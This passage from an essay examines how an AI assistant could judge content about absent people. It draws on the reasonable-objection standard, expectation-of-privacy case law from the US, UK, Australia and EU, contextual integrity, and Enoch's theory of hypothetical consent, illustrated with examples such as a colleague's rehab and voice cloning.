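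Tobia concluded that people judge what is reasonable by combining what is common with what is good. Predictions that used both averages and ideals were clearly more accurate than predictions from either alone, except when people in the third experiment judged what was reasonable without a legal setting. There, the ideal alone predicted their answers almost as well as the combination did. All his questions asked for quantities, and none concerned exposing another person's private life.

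If people judge objections in the same mixed way, common practice will affect the result. As more people paste their friends' messages into chatbots, a friend who objects may come to seem less reasonable, even if nobody thinks the practice has become better. Everyday usage also differs from Scanlon's. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, finds that the evidence counts against treating ordinary reasonableness as a cost-benefit calculation or as a demanding moral criterion like Scanlon's. A developer who tells an assistant to avoid content that people would "reasonably" object to should therefore specify which sense of the word applies.

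Feminist critics doubt that the reasonable person was ever neutral. Courts long used the term "reasonable man", and Jewel (2019) describes this figure as a male, a disciplinarian father and a judge, whose "reason" has historically justified inequality. The legal scholar Mayo Moran argued in *Rethinking the Reasonable Person* (2003) that judges confuse what is ordinary with what is acceptable, which lets stereotypes into their decisions. For example, they excused careless boys because recklessness seemed natural in boys, but were less forgiving of girls. Moran wanted to keep an objective standard but base it on proper regard for other people's interests rather than normal behaviour. Spruill and Lewis (2023), in *How Do People Come to Judge What Is “Reasonable”?*, add that people's social circumstances affect what they judge reasonable.

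Stereotypes can distort judgements about what a person would object to, as well as about the person's conduct. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful farewell card for a male colleague and wants it to mention his boyfriend. Someone who pictures a typical office worker sees nothing to object to, since people mention each other's partners all the time. But if the colleague has told only the user that he is gay, the card could seriously harm him by outing him at work.

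One reply is to ask whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would object. The ALRC reports that two of the judges in Campbell's case, Baroness Hale and Lord Hope, had in mind a reasonable person in the exposed person's position. In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a US appeals court judged a sexual harassment claim from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman. The assistant would likewise ask whether a reasonable man who is not out at work would object to the card, and he plainly would.

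This reply needs a limit, because a test that included everything about the person would only predict their reaction. A "reasonable person" who shared all the abusive husband's beliefs would object to his wife's account. Scanlon's generic reasons suggest a limit. The test should include circumstances that change what someone stands to lose, such as not being out at work, but exclude beliefs about what others owe them, such as the husband's belief that his wife must protect his reputation. Religion is a harder case. A woman who covers her hair for religious reasons might object to an AI image that shows it uncovered. Her objection depends on a belief, but anyone has reason to want others to respect their religious commitments.

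People disagree about how much the test should consider the individual's own traits. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, asked 50 people to consider eleven fictional legal cases and rate, from 0 to 100, whether a juror should imagine each of several kinds of reasonable person. A generic reasonable person scored 68 on average. A reasonable person who shared one of the defendant's demographic traits, such as being a woman, scored 55, and one who shared a personality trait or preference scored 52. Ratings for these last two kinds were sharply divided, with many near one end of the scale or the other. The participants were judging people who had caused harm, so they might be more willing to consider the personal traits of someone who had only been written about.

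### Permission unless there is an objection

An assistant following the reasonable-objection standard helps unless it finds a reason not to, while one following a consent standard declines unless it finds permission. The difference matters most when the assistant knows little about the absent person. Suppose a user uploads an old class photograph of thirty people and asks for a caption. A consent rule requires all thirty to agree, so one classmate who never answers can block the caption, even if they don't care either way. Under an objection rule, the assistant writes the caption unless it would give someone a good reason to complain.

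The default also determines who is worse off when the assistant can't tell whether someone would object. A default of prohibition denies users help that nobody would have minded, while a default of permission harms absent people when the assistant fails to foresee their objections, as it might with the farewell card. People with unusual circumstances are most at risk, because their objections are the hardest to guess.

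Opt-out rules usually come with a notice, so a customer who doesn't want marketing emails can say no. The divorcing friend gets no notice, so her silence is not evidence that she doesn't mind. "Unless she objects" therefore has to mean "unless the assistant can foresee that she would object". English judges have reasoned similarly about the press. The ALRC quotes *Murray v Big Pictures*, a case about photographs of a child taken secretly in the street, in which the Court of Appeal noted that the photographer had no doubt known that the parents "would have objected".

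An assistant could use different defaults for different requests. It could prohibit sexual images of real people by default, because missing an objection there is serious, and allow a reply to a divorcing friend by default, because it can avoid most of the intrusion by leaving out details.

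## Reasonable expectations of privacy and contextual norms

Judges have been deciding for decades whether people could expect a matter to stay private, so the expectation-of-privacy test has a body of real cases that Scanlon's theory lacks. The earliest cases were about the police, but courts in England and Australia now also apply the test to newspapers and private individuals.

### Katz and the limits of the American test

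In the 1960s, FBI agents investigating illegal gambling attached a listening device to a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz's side of his calls. The US Supreme Court held in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Later courts adopted a test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion. Spencer's *Reasonable Expectations and the Erosion of Privacy* describes its two parts: the person must actually expect privacy, and the expectation must be "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'" The words "prepared to recognize" allow both a predictive and a normative reading.

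The US Supreme Court has held that customers cannot reasonably expect privacy in what they voluntarily give to a bank or telephone company, and that a suspect cannot reasonably expect his accomplices to keep quiet. By that reasoning, the divorcing friend accepted the risk of disclosure when she described her marriage in a text message. California's highest court disagreed about bank records, partly because customers and bank officials testified that they expected banks to use the records only internally. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to apply its rule to phone companies' records of customers' locations.

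The Fourth Amendment restricts the government and not private speakers, so a user who pastes the friend's messages into a chatbot cannot violate it. The rulings are also a poor moral guide for an assistant. Almost every request about an absent person involves something she told somebody or somebody saw, so a developer who borrowed the strict American rule would conclude that absent people have hardly any privacy.

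### The English test

English courts apply the expectation-of-privacy test to newspapers and other private parties in claims for misuse of private information. The court first decides whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. If she did, the court weighs her privacy against the publisher's freedom of expression, and neither right takes automatic priority. In *Campbell v. MGN*, Baroness Hale called the expectation of privacy a threshold and thought the publisher would often win at the second stage.

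The House of Lords considered the *Mirror*'s story about Naomi Campbell in five parts: that she was addicted to drugs, that she was having treatment, that the treatment was at Narcotics Anonymous, the details of her attendance, and the photographs. Campbell had told interviewers that, unlike many models, she did not take drugs. Her lawyers accepted that the paper could correct this by reporting the addiction and the fact of treatment. She won on the other three parts by three votes to two. Lord Hope reasoned that even a small hint that the public is watching may lead an addict to delay or cut short treatment. He would have found the two sides about equal on the text alone, but he found for Campbell because the paper also printed secretly taken photographs.

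The *Mirror*'s article was sympathetic and praised Campbell's efforts to recover, but Lord Carswell held that the newspaper's sympathetic motive was no defence. This is a warning to assistants, since many users who reveal things about other people mean well. The judges also assessed parts of the story separately, and an assistant can use the same method to write most of what a user wants while leaving out one detail.

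The child photographed in the street in the Court of Appeal's *Murray v Big Pictures (UK) Ltd* (2008) was J. K. Rowling's son David, then 19 months old. The boy noticed nothing and suffered no distress, and the first judge threw out the claim. The appeal judges allowed it to go to trial because a child has his own right to privacy, separate from his parents'. They also listed circumstances that a court should consider, now known as the Murray factors:

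- the claimant's attributes
- the activity the claimant was engaged in
- where it happened
- the nature and purpose of the intrusion
- the absence of consent, and whether the publisher knew of it or could infer it
- the effect on the claimant
- how, and for what purposes, the information reached the publisher.

In *Bloomberg LP v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation generally have a reasonable expectation of privacy about the investigation until they are charged. Bloomberg had reported an investigation into a businessman, using a confidential letter from the investigators. The judges reasoned that other people will usually think worse of a suspect, despite Bloomberg's argument that the public knows suspects are innocent until proven guilty. They said the presumption of innocence is a rule for criminal trials. They also held that private life can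 include business activities.

5RB's *ZXC v Bloomberg LP* calls the rule a "legitimate starting point" and not a legal presumption, so the facts of a case can still lead to a different conclusion. Suppose a user wants a staff newsletter to report that the police are investigating a manager. The assistant would start by assuming that the manager can expect privacy. If the investigation concerned money missing from the staff pension fund, the employees' interest in knowing might still justify the report at the second stage.

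### A colleague's stay in rehab

Suppose a user asks for a post welcoming her colleague Daniel back on a professional network, and wants it to mention his six weeks in rehab. She is proud of him and means it kindly.

Daniel works in accounts and has never sought publicity, so he has no public role that would weaken his claim. The post would reveal that he was treated for addiction, and the judges in *Campbell* regarded details of such treatment as health information even when it consisted of meetings with other addicts. He was treated in a clinic, where passers-by could not see him. The post would name him to several hundred people, including possible future employers. Its friendly purpose does not distinguish it from the *Mirror*'s article, which also had a friendly purpose.

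The assistant's only evidence about Daniel's consent is what the user says. If she mentions that he told everyone else he was travelling, that is good evidence that he would refuse, and the Court of Appeal accepted a similar inference in *Murray*. The effect on Daniel could be that he loses a promotion or finds it harder to stay sober. The user knows about the rehab only because Daniel told her so that she could look after his clients.

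All seven factors support Daniel's expectation of privacy, so the assistant moves to the second stage and considers what the user would lose if the post didn't mention rehab. Baroness Hale ranked political speech highest and saw little value in the intimate details of a fashion model's life. A post welcoming someone back to work has some value, but it has almost as much without mentioning rehab. The assistant should write the post, leave out that detail and tell the user why.

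The factors are less helpful when some favor privacy and others favor disclosure. If Daniel told his whole team about the rehab at a meeting and the post is for the team's private channel, the information is still medical, but everyone who would read it heard it from him. The appeal judges did not say how much weight each factor should get. In *Campbell*, all five judges believed they were applying the same principles but split three to two, and Lord Carswell observed that the weighing may well lead different people to different conclusions.

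The user might instead ask the assistant privately how to support Daniel when he returns. An AI company then receives his name and medical history, but nobody who knows him learns anything new. The intrusion is much smaller, and the request is meant to help him. The user also has a stronger interest in getting advice than in decorating a post, so this request probably passes.

Some intrusions involve no publication. *Determining Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in the Intrusion into Seclusion Tort* (Fussey, 2016) discusses *C v Holland* (2012), in which a New Zealand court allowed a woman to sue a man who had hidden a camera and filmed her in the shower, even though he had not passed the film to anyone. Asking for advice about Daniel is different, since the user already knows about the rehab. A request to search his photographs and calendar for signs that he is drinking again is closer to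 the hidden camera, because the user would be trying to find out something he had kept from her.

### Australian and European versions

The ALRC's *Reasonable Expectation of Privacy* proposed a list of considerations for Australian courts. The list overlaps with the Murray factors, but adds the means used to get the information, including any technology, and whether the information was already public. It also includes how the information was held or communicated, for instance in private correspondence or a diary. That factor would help the divorcing friend, whose words come from private messages. A court could also consider the person's age, occupation and cultural background, and whether they had invited publicity or shown a wish for privacy.

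Australians have been able to sue for serious invasions of privacy since 10 June 2025, as Leder and Ferrali explain. Mondaq's *Statutory tort for serious invasion of privacy* lists what a claimant must show:

- the defendant intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her
- a person in her position would have had a reasonable expectation of privacy
- the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly
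- the invasion was serious
- the public interest in her privacy outweighed any competing public interest.

A person suing under Australia's law on serious invasions of privacy does not have to prove damage, so the law is not a harm standard. But it does not cover careless users or minor intrusions, both of which are common in everyday requests to an assistant. According to Simpsons' *Serious invasion of privacy*, consent is a defence and journalism has an exemption.

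Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025) describes the first published judgment, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, from October 2025. Judge Gibson granted an urgent temporary injunction in a dispute about an alleged extortion campaign, in which the defendant had put wedding photographs online. Leder, Austin and colleagues report that two of her reasons were that people intend wedding photographs to be "as private as possible", and that the couple were not public figures and had not meant to publish theirs. She had to decide only whether there was a serious question to try, so the ruling is an early indication of how courts will read the law. Still, it suggests that information can be private without being embarrassing.

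A later Australian case, *AB v ABC*, involved a threat to disclose text messages. The court granted a temporary injunction under the older law of breach of confidence, which protects information received in confidence. According to a commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), there is little doubt that the disclosure would have been a serious invasion of privacy, and the case shows that breach of confidence still fills gaps in the new law. For AI content, the older law has the advantage of starting from the relationship in which one person confided in another.

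European data-protection law uses reasonable expectations to help decide when an organisation may use personal data without consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sometimes allows this if the organisation has a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. Recital 47, an explanatory passage in the regulation, says that this assessment should consider what people reasonably expect given their relationship with the organisation, including whether they could have expected the use at the time and in the context of the data's collection.

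Daniel has no relationship with the company behind his colleague's assistant, so he could hardly expect the assistant to save his rehab stay in its memory. Even if the company had a legitimate interest in saving it, the GDPR requires a further justification for health data.

The GDPR exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, but a public post usually falls outside that exemption. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under an earlier law, a Swedish church volunteer had written on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The European Court of Justice held that the injury was health data and that a website open to everyone was not a household matter. The user's post about Daniel raises much the same problem. The exemption probably covers her private request for advice, but it does not cover the company that runs the assistant.

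### Falling expectations

A test based on expectations can become circular. People expect the privacy they are used to, so if courts protect only what people expect, anyone powerful enough to change what people are used to can also change what courts protect.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) shows how this might happen. Police pointed a thermal camera at a house from across the street to detect the lamps a man was using to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search, partly because such cameras were "not in general public use". Spencer concludes that people may lose this protection if thermal cameras become common.

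He also describes how expectations of privacy erode. There is always a grey area between what people clearly expect to be private and what they clearly don't, and companies can move into it one small step at a time. People get used to each step and forget that they once had more privacy. Courts then judge the next step against the lowered expectation, so they never consider the total loss.

AI assistants could follow this pattern. First a user pastes in a few messages from a friend. Then a plugin searches years of the friend's messages, as ChatGPT's now can. A later product might tell the user every week which friends seem depressed. If people are used to the plugin by then, the weekly report may look like a small addition. Companies that sell assistants would also be changing the expectations that are supposed to limit what they do.

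The usual reply is that the test concerns what people are entitled to expect. The ALRC quotes Justice Binnie of Canada's Supreme Court, who reasoned that someone who fears her telephone is bugged no longer expects her calls to be private but has not lost her right to privacy. He therefore called the expectation of privacy "a normative rather than a descriptive standard". The US Supreme Court made a similar concession in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). If the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy at home, and the court said it would then have to ask what they ought to be able to expect. European data-protection authorities, in draft guidance from 2024, likewise distinguish reasonable expectations from common practice in an industry.

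Under this reply, companies can't remove people's privacy simply by ignoring it, but someone then has to decide what people are entitled to. Binnie's remark comes from *R v Tessling* (2004), which also concerned a heat-sensing camera aimed at a house. Calling the standard normative did not give Canadians more protection, because his court allowed the police to use the camera without a warrant, which the American judges in *Kyllo* had forbidden.

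A fall in expectations of privacy isn't always a loss. Many people now publish holiday photographs that their grandparents would have kept in an album, and an assistant that treated such photographs as secrets would be annoying. The ALRC concludes that privacy standards must be able to change but are not "infinitely flexible". That seems right, though it doesn't help a developer tell a harmless change from a harmful one.

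### What people expect and what courts decide

Judges usually decide what privacy society expects without surveying the public. As Spencer describes, Slobogin and Schumacher tested judges' assumptions in 1993 by surveying nearly 200 people about 50 kinds of government search, from the least to the most intrusive. Participants considered it highly intrusive for the police to read someone's bank records, although the Supreme Court had held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. They also considered undercover agents more intrusive than the Court's rulings suggest. The sample was small and did not represent the American population. A person can also find a search intrusive and still expect it to happen.

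Kugler and Strahilevitz (2015) surveyed a larger and more representative sample of more than a thousand American adults about the kind of tracking at issue in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Several justices had suggested that people expect the police might follow a car briefly, but not that they would record its movements for a month. For most of the people surveyed, how long the tracking lasted made little difference to whether they thought it violated an expectation of privacy.

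Kugler and Strahilevitz then tested the circularity objection. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unexpectedly ruled that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. They surveyed representative samples of Americans just before the decision, just after it, and one and two years later. Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly after the ruling, but only among the roughly 40% of people who had heard of it. A year later the increase had disappeared.

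This is good evidence that a single court ruling does little to change what people expect, but it doesn't address Spencer's worry that expectations fall as people live with a technology for years. The surveys are also about the police. Someone may strongly object to a detective reading her messages but not mind a friend showing them to a chatbot, or the other way round.

Even Supreme Court justices can be wrong about what ordinary people expect. Developers therefore need to check a language model's confident claim that "most people would expect this" against what people say they expect.

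### Contextual integrity

The legal scholar Kirsty Hughes has tried to tie expectations of privacy more closely to social life. According to Fussey's summary, she thinks people use three kinds of barrier to keep others out. A locked door is a physical barrier, and asking someone not to look is a behavioural one. Normative barriers are social rules that everyone is supposed to know, such as not watching a person in the shower. Friends who confide in each other usually rely on such rules instead of saying "please don't repeat this".

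Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains in more detail what these social rules cover. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that people who care about privacy mainly want information to flow in ways that suit the setting it came from, rather than to be kept secret. For example, patients tell doctors things they would not tell their employers, and they do not feel they have given up their privacy by doing so.

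Nissenbaum describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information flows). When Daniel tells his doctor about his drinking, he is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the information is medical, and the transmission principle is confidentiality.

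Changing one parameter can change whether a disclosure is acceptable. The doctor may tell a specialist who is treating Daniel, but she violates his privacy if the recipient is his employer. A colleague who announces Daniel's rehab to the office wrongs him, though Daniel could announce it himself. The colleague may announce her own rehab, or tell the office that Daniel prefers tea to coffee. She should normally keep quiet about his drinking, but she may tell a paramedic about it if he collapses, because an emergency changes the transmission principle.

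Survey evidence supports the idea that people judge particular flows of information and do not simply sort information into private and public. Apthorpe and colleagues (2018) asked 1,731 American adults about 3,840 possible flows from devices in people's homes, such as sleep monitors and door locks. The answers varied with the recipient and the conditions. For example, people were more accepting when the device's owner had consented, and less accepting when a company would use the information for advertising or keep it indefinitely.

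An assistant can also apply the theory to the divorcing friend's messages. People have long asked a sister or another friend how to comfort someone, and the accepted practice is to share only what the adviser needs and trust her to keep it to herself. Asking an assistant has a similar purpose, but the messages now go to a company, which may store them, let its staff review some of them or train new models on them. If the company does none of these things, the flow of information is much closer to the one the friend would recognise. Whether sharing the messages is appropriate therefore depends partly on settings that both friends may be unaware of.

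Existing norms can be bad. In many places people once treated a husband's violence as a family matter that his wife should not discuss with outsiders. If privacy meant following the norms of the setting, an assistant would have to refuse to help her prepare an account of the violence for her lawyer. Nissenbaum recognises this danger, which she calls the tyranny of convention.

Her answer is to give established norms the benefit of the doubt but allow arguments against them. When a new practice breaks a norm, one compares the old and new flows of information by who gains and who loses, how each affects values such as freedom and fairness, and which better serves the purposes of the setting. The norm of silence about violence fails on all of these grounds because it endangers the wife, increases her husband's power over her and does nothing for the purposes of a marriage.

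The same comparison answers the erosion objection better than simply calling the test normative. Suppose that in ten years almost everyone lets an assistant read all the messages their friends send them. On Nissenbaum's account, the practice's popularity would not justify it. Its justification would depend on whether people could still confide in each other, as friendship requires, and whether the assistant's help made up for any loss. If people had started leaving important things out of their messages, that would count heavily against it.

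People may still disagree about what a setting is for, and settings overlap. Daniel's colleague might also be his closest friend. Friends can reasonably talk to each other's families about a worrying relapse, while colleagues generally shouldn't, and the theory does not determine which role she has when she writes to his brother. AI assistants are also so new that few settled norms apply to them, so anyone using the theory has to compare them with sisters, doctors and diaries. Still, the five parameters are definite enough that researchers have built tests for language models around them.

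### Content that reveals nothing private

Both approaches are about information, and much of what people ask assistants to write about others contains no private information. A user could ask for a short story in which Daniel, under his own name, is a cowardly pirate. She could also ask for a parody of the long, cheerful emails he sends to the whole office, or a cruel limerick about his nose. None of these would reveal anything Daniel could have expected to keep private. He may reasonably object to the limerick, but his objection would have to be that it is cruel.

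Realistic inventions are a partial exception. The UK Supreme Court noted in *ZXC* that the tort of misuse of private information protects people "regardless of the truth or falsity of the information". If the user invented Daniel's rehab stay and readers might believe it, he could still complain that she had published a story about his health. He would have no such claim over the pirate story, since nobody would take it for a report about his life.

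The expectation of privacy standard is harder to apply to a person's likeness. Baroness Hale said in *Campbell* that English law recognises no right to one's own image, and that Campbell could not have complained about a picture of herself popping out for a bottle of milk. The secret deepfake in Öhman's example reveals no fact about the woman it depicts, which helps explain why lawmakers dealt with such images through separate rules on consent.

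A supporter of contextual integrity could reply that the woman posted her photographs for friends and followers, so using a program to turn them into pornography breaks the norms under which she shared them. But someone could use the same program to turn the same photographs into a birthday card, and the subject, sender, recipient and type of information would be identical. The supporter can distinguish the two cases by counting the purpose as part of the transmission principle, but then somebody has to judge which purposes are acceptable, and the pornography is worse because of the picture the program produces.

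## Hypothetical consent in moral philosophy

A standard of hypothetical consent applies to any content about a person, whether or not it reveals something private. Daniel could accept or refuse being portrayed as a cowardly pirate, just as he could a mention of his time in rehab. But nobody has asked him about either, and philosophers disagree about whether an answer someone never gave can make a moral difference.

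Moral philosophers usually illustrate hypothetical consent with a medical example. A patient arrives at an emergency room unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for a transfusion, and she can't give it. It still seems that they may go ahead, because she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, adds a case in which the person actively refuses. A man is about to walk onto a bridge he doesn't know is unstable, and there is no time to find an interpreter to warn him. Someone may hold him back against his will, perhaps because he would have changed his plans if he had known.

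Hypothetical consent, in which the person never actually answers, is easy to confuse with kinds of actual consent. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, gives the example of a woman who promises a friend a lift to the airport if the garage hasn't finished repairing the friend's car. She has actually agreed, although the situation may never arise. Tacit consent, which people give through their behaviour, is also actual, and so is consent given afterwards. If the divorcing friend reads the user's draft after it is written and approves of it, she has actually consented. Chwang, in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that such consent can also make an intervention permissible.

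### Two objections

Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it. A woman who agrees to lend her car makes it permissible for a friend to drive it. If she has not agreed, it is hard to see how the friend can rely on the fact that she would have. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent to telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

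The best-known version of this objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have accepted an offer of $100 for it. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. It would be unfair to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. Enoch adapts Dworkin's point about contracts to consent.

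Dworkin accepted that a doctor may rely on what an unconscious patient would have said. The patient was already inclined to accept the transfusion when the doctor decided, so he "lost nothing by not being consulted". The owner of the painting, by contrast, would have agreed only in circumstances that no longer hold. Similarly, the divorcing friend might have laughed at a comic poem about her marriage two years ago, when she was happy in it, but that does not support a user's request for the poem now.

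Another objection grants that the prediction is relevant but denies that it adds anything. In Dworkin's poker example, the players discover mid-hand that the deck is one card short. One player proposes throwing in the hand, and a second, who is about to win, refuses. The first can point out that the second would have agreed to this before the game. Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to how fair the proposal is. If the second player could show that it was unfair, his hypothetical agreement would not commit him to it.

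Enoch calls the general form of this objection the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the unconscious patient, it runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of something further, then the original thing holds because of the further one.
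4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

If the argument is sound, there is little point in asking whether Daniel would agree to a parody of his cheerful emails. The user could instead consider the reasons that would have persuaded him, such as that the parody is affectionate. His likely answer could still be useful as evidence. Enoch compares it to the question "What would Jesus do?", which a Christian can use as a guide without thinking that an act is right because Jesus would do it. He suggests that hypothetical consent may be only evidence when little is at stake, as when someone gently touches a sleeping train passenger to wake him at the last stop. Many requests to an assistant are more like this case than the emergency room case, where Enoch thinks hypothetical consent is more than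 evidence.

### Many reasons, one answer

Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument up to its fourth step and denies that the fifth follows. His reply relies on multiple realisability, the idea that different underlying facts can produce the same higher-level fact. Suppose any of three physical structures would make a material soluble in water, and some biological process depends only on the material being soluble. Solubility is then the best explanation of the process. Citing the particular structure would be less informative, because either of the others would have had the same result.

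The patient might have agreed to the transfusion because she feared death, trusted doctors blindly, loved life, felt a duty to her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then the fact that she would have agreed makes the transfusion permissible. Actual consent works in much the same way, since a woman who lends a friend her car does not usually have to explain why before the friend may drive it.

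This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. To find out whether it does, Enoch asks when it is legitimate to idealise, or replace people's actual responses with the ones they would have under better conditions. He answers that this depends on why the actual responses mattered in the first place. People look for water because they are thirsty, and imaginary water does not relieve thirst. A philosopher who defines red things as things that look red may be able to refer instead to how they would look in good light, if the reasons for the original definition allow it. Whether hypothetical consent matters in a given case therefore depends on why the person's actual agreement matters there and whether a hypothetical answer would meet the same concern.

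### Religious conviction and fear of needles

Enoch begins his own answer by comparing two patients who would both refuse a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds, and the other is terrified of needles. If both are unconscious, Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the anxious patient and perhaps must. He is unsure whether the doctor may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is at least more problematic.

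Both patients would have said no if awake, so their answers don't explain the difference between them. Nor does what they would have said if fully rational, since one can suppose that the anxious patient would then lose his fear and the Christian Scientist her faith. Their feelings afterwards don't explain it either. The Christian Scientist might be glad to have survived, and Enoch thinks the doctor would still have had more reason to hesitate over her.

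He concludes that the two cases differ in how deep each refusal goes. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he looks at people's desires about their own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse and also wants to be someone who refuses, because her religion is part of how she sees herself. The anxious patient would probably be glad to lose his fear. Overriding her refusal is therefore an assault on her self, while overriding his goes against a fear that he regards as a nuisance.

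A sceptic could say that only the deep commitments now matter and the hypothetical answer is again irrelevant. Enoch replies that a doctor respects the commitment because it is the patient's own, whatever the religion, and need not think that Christian Science is true. He also imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist who believes as firmly as anyone but would have given in and asked for the blood if he had been awake. Enoch isn't sure what the doctor should do. He thinks this case differs both from that of a believer who would have held out and from that of a non-believer, which suggests that the commitment and the hypothetical answer both matter.

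The distinction matters when the absent person is a friend who detests AI. Under Scanlon's theory, her hatred of AI does not by itself strengthen her objection to a user giving her messages to a chatbot, but on Enoch's account it might. If she has campaigned against AI for years and arranges her life to avoid it, the user would go against one of her deep commitments, which counts even if her opinion of AI is mistaken. If she merely finds chatbots creepy and wishes she didn't, her reaction is more like a fear of needles than a deep commitment.

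Even then, the user can't simply ignore the friend's objection. Overriding the anxious patient's fear saves his life, while overriding the friend's objection gets her at most a better-worded message. The user also has a motive to dismiss her objection as a hang-up. Enoch worries about letting a state judge which of its citizens' commitments are deep, and it is not obvious that a company running an assistant for millions of people should do so either.

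### Nonalienation and sovereignty

Enoch thinks consent protects two parts of autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation is living by one's own deep commitments. A Christian Scientist loses some of it if she receives a blood transfusion that goes against her religious commitments. Sovereignty is having the final say over a matter, even a trivial one. In Enoch's example, a daughter refuses to pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but if he insists, the decision is his because it is his body and his dinner.

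Hypothetical consent can satisfy the concern for nonalienation, because if we treat someone as her deep commitments would lead her to choose, she can go on living by them. It can't satisfy the concern for sovereignty, which requires that the person actually make the decision herself. If the father has asked for the salt, it does not matter that he would have declined it under other conditions.

Enoch's clearest case is sex, where he holds that sovereignty matters so much that hypothetical consent generally cannot replace actual consent. If someone has said no, the claim that she would have said yes if she had been less tired or better informed does not make sex permissible. He allows for complications, such as a person who wakes a long-term partner with a touch that would need actual consent in other settings. He takes a similar view of politics, where a dictator would still be a dictator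 even if he governed exactly as everyone's deep commitments required.

Sovereignty can leave room for small corrections. An editor who fixes what seems to be a slip in a composer's score may be respecting her final say over the music. But if she insists that it isn't a mistake, he can't change it anyway and claim to respect her final say. Much the same is true of an assistant that corrects a typing error in a quotation from the friend's messages.

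When an absent person has the final say over AI content about her, an assistant could be right that she would agree and still lack permission. Enoch thinks this sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious, because she can't exercise it. Most absent people in AI requests are conscious and can be reached. Users often don't ask them because asking is awkward, slow or likely to lead to a refusal, but none of these reasons makes the person unable to decide.

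However, a person does not get to decide everything that concerns her. The divorcing friend has no final say over whether the user seeks advice about comforting her, just as she could not forbid the user to ask a sister, but her wishes still matter to how the user seeks it. For such a request, hypothetical consent can be a useful standard even though the user could ask her.

### Faces and voices

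Enoch does not discuss images or voices, but his distinction can be extended to them. Kirkpatrick's argument about deepfakes is in effect that people have sovereignty over their likeness. If a person's face and voice are like the chequebook in the forgery example, a correct guess that she would have agreed to a deepfake does not license it, just as A's willingness to pay did not license the forged cheque.

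Sexual images are the strongest candidates for cases where hypothetical consent is not enough. Enoch gives several reasons for treating sex differently from a transfusion, and they apply fairly well to these images. Someone who makes a sexual image of an acquaintance lacks a doctor's powerful reason to act for the patient's own good. A patient's lack of objection may be enough for a transfusion, but people want more than that from a sexual partner, and plausibly from the subject of a sexual picture. English law on intimate images already requires more than hypothetical consent, since a belief that the person would have agreed is no defence.

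Commercial uses may also require actual consent. In *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, Simons quotes the legal scholar Heidi Hurd's list of things that consent transforms. According to the list, consent turns theft into a gift and the commercial appropriation of someone's name and likeness into a biography. This supports the view that actual consent matters to such uses. It doesn't settle whether predicted consent could ever replace it, and biographers often write without their subjects' permission.

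People plausibly have the final say over realistic simulations that make them appear to act or speak, and especially over sexual ones. Their sovereignty does not extend to every use of their likeness. If it did, even the uses that Kirkpatrick exempts from consent, such as a crude cartoon of a politician, would be wrong.

Harmless simulations are a hard case even for this narrower view. Suppose a team is making a birthday video for Daniel, and a user wants an assistant to clone the voice of a colleague, Priya, so that she seems to sing along. Priya is on a flight and can't be asked, but she would certainly say yes. On the narrower view, the user should wait until she lands. Many people would find that overcautious and could reasonably reply that sovereignty varies in strength. Enoch makes this point about the body, where he thinks sex matters more than other kinds of contact. A song in Priya's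 voice would then be a minor trespass at most, while an endorsement or a confession in her voice would be a serious one, even if the user had correctly guessed that she would consent.

### The colleague who wants to be asked

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil describes an absent colleague whose book someone wants to borrow. He would gladly lend it if asked, but would resent anyone taking it without asking. The case, which Enoch discusses briefly, exposes an ambiguity in the hypothetical consent standard. The standard could mean that a person would consent if asked, which is true of this colleague, or that he would not mind not being asked, which is false.

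Absent people often have the same attitude to content about themselves. Daniel might happily let a colleague mention his rehab in a speech if she asked him first and showed him the wording. Hearing it for the first time in front of the whole office would be quite different, even if she used words he would have approved. Being asked would have let him prepare, change a phrase or tell his parents beforehand, and it would have shown that she regarded the story as his.

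People might also refuse, if asked, something they would welcome. A modest man might say no if his friends asked whether he wanted a comic poem for his retirement, because saying yes would feel vain, but be delighted if they read one out without asking. Enoch mentions a more serious case of this kind, in which a patient deeply wants a transfusion but believes her religion forbids her to consent to one. He doesn't know whether the doctor should give it to her.

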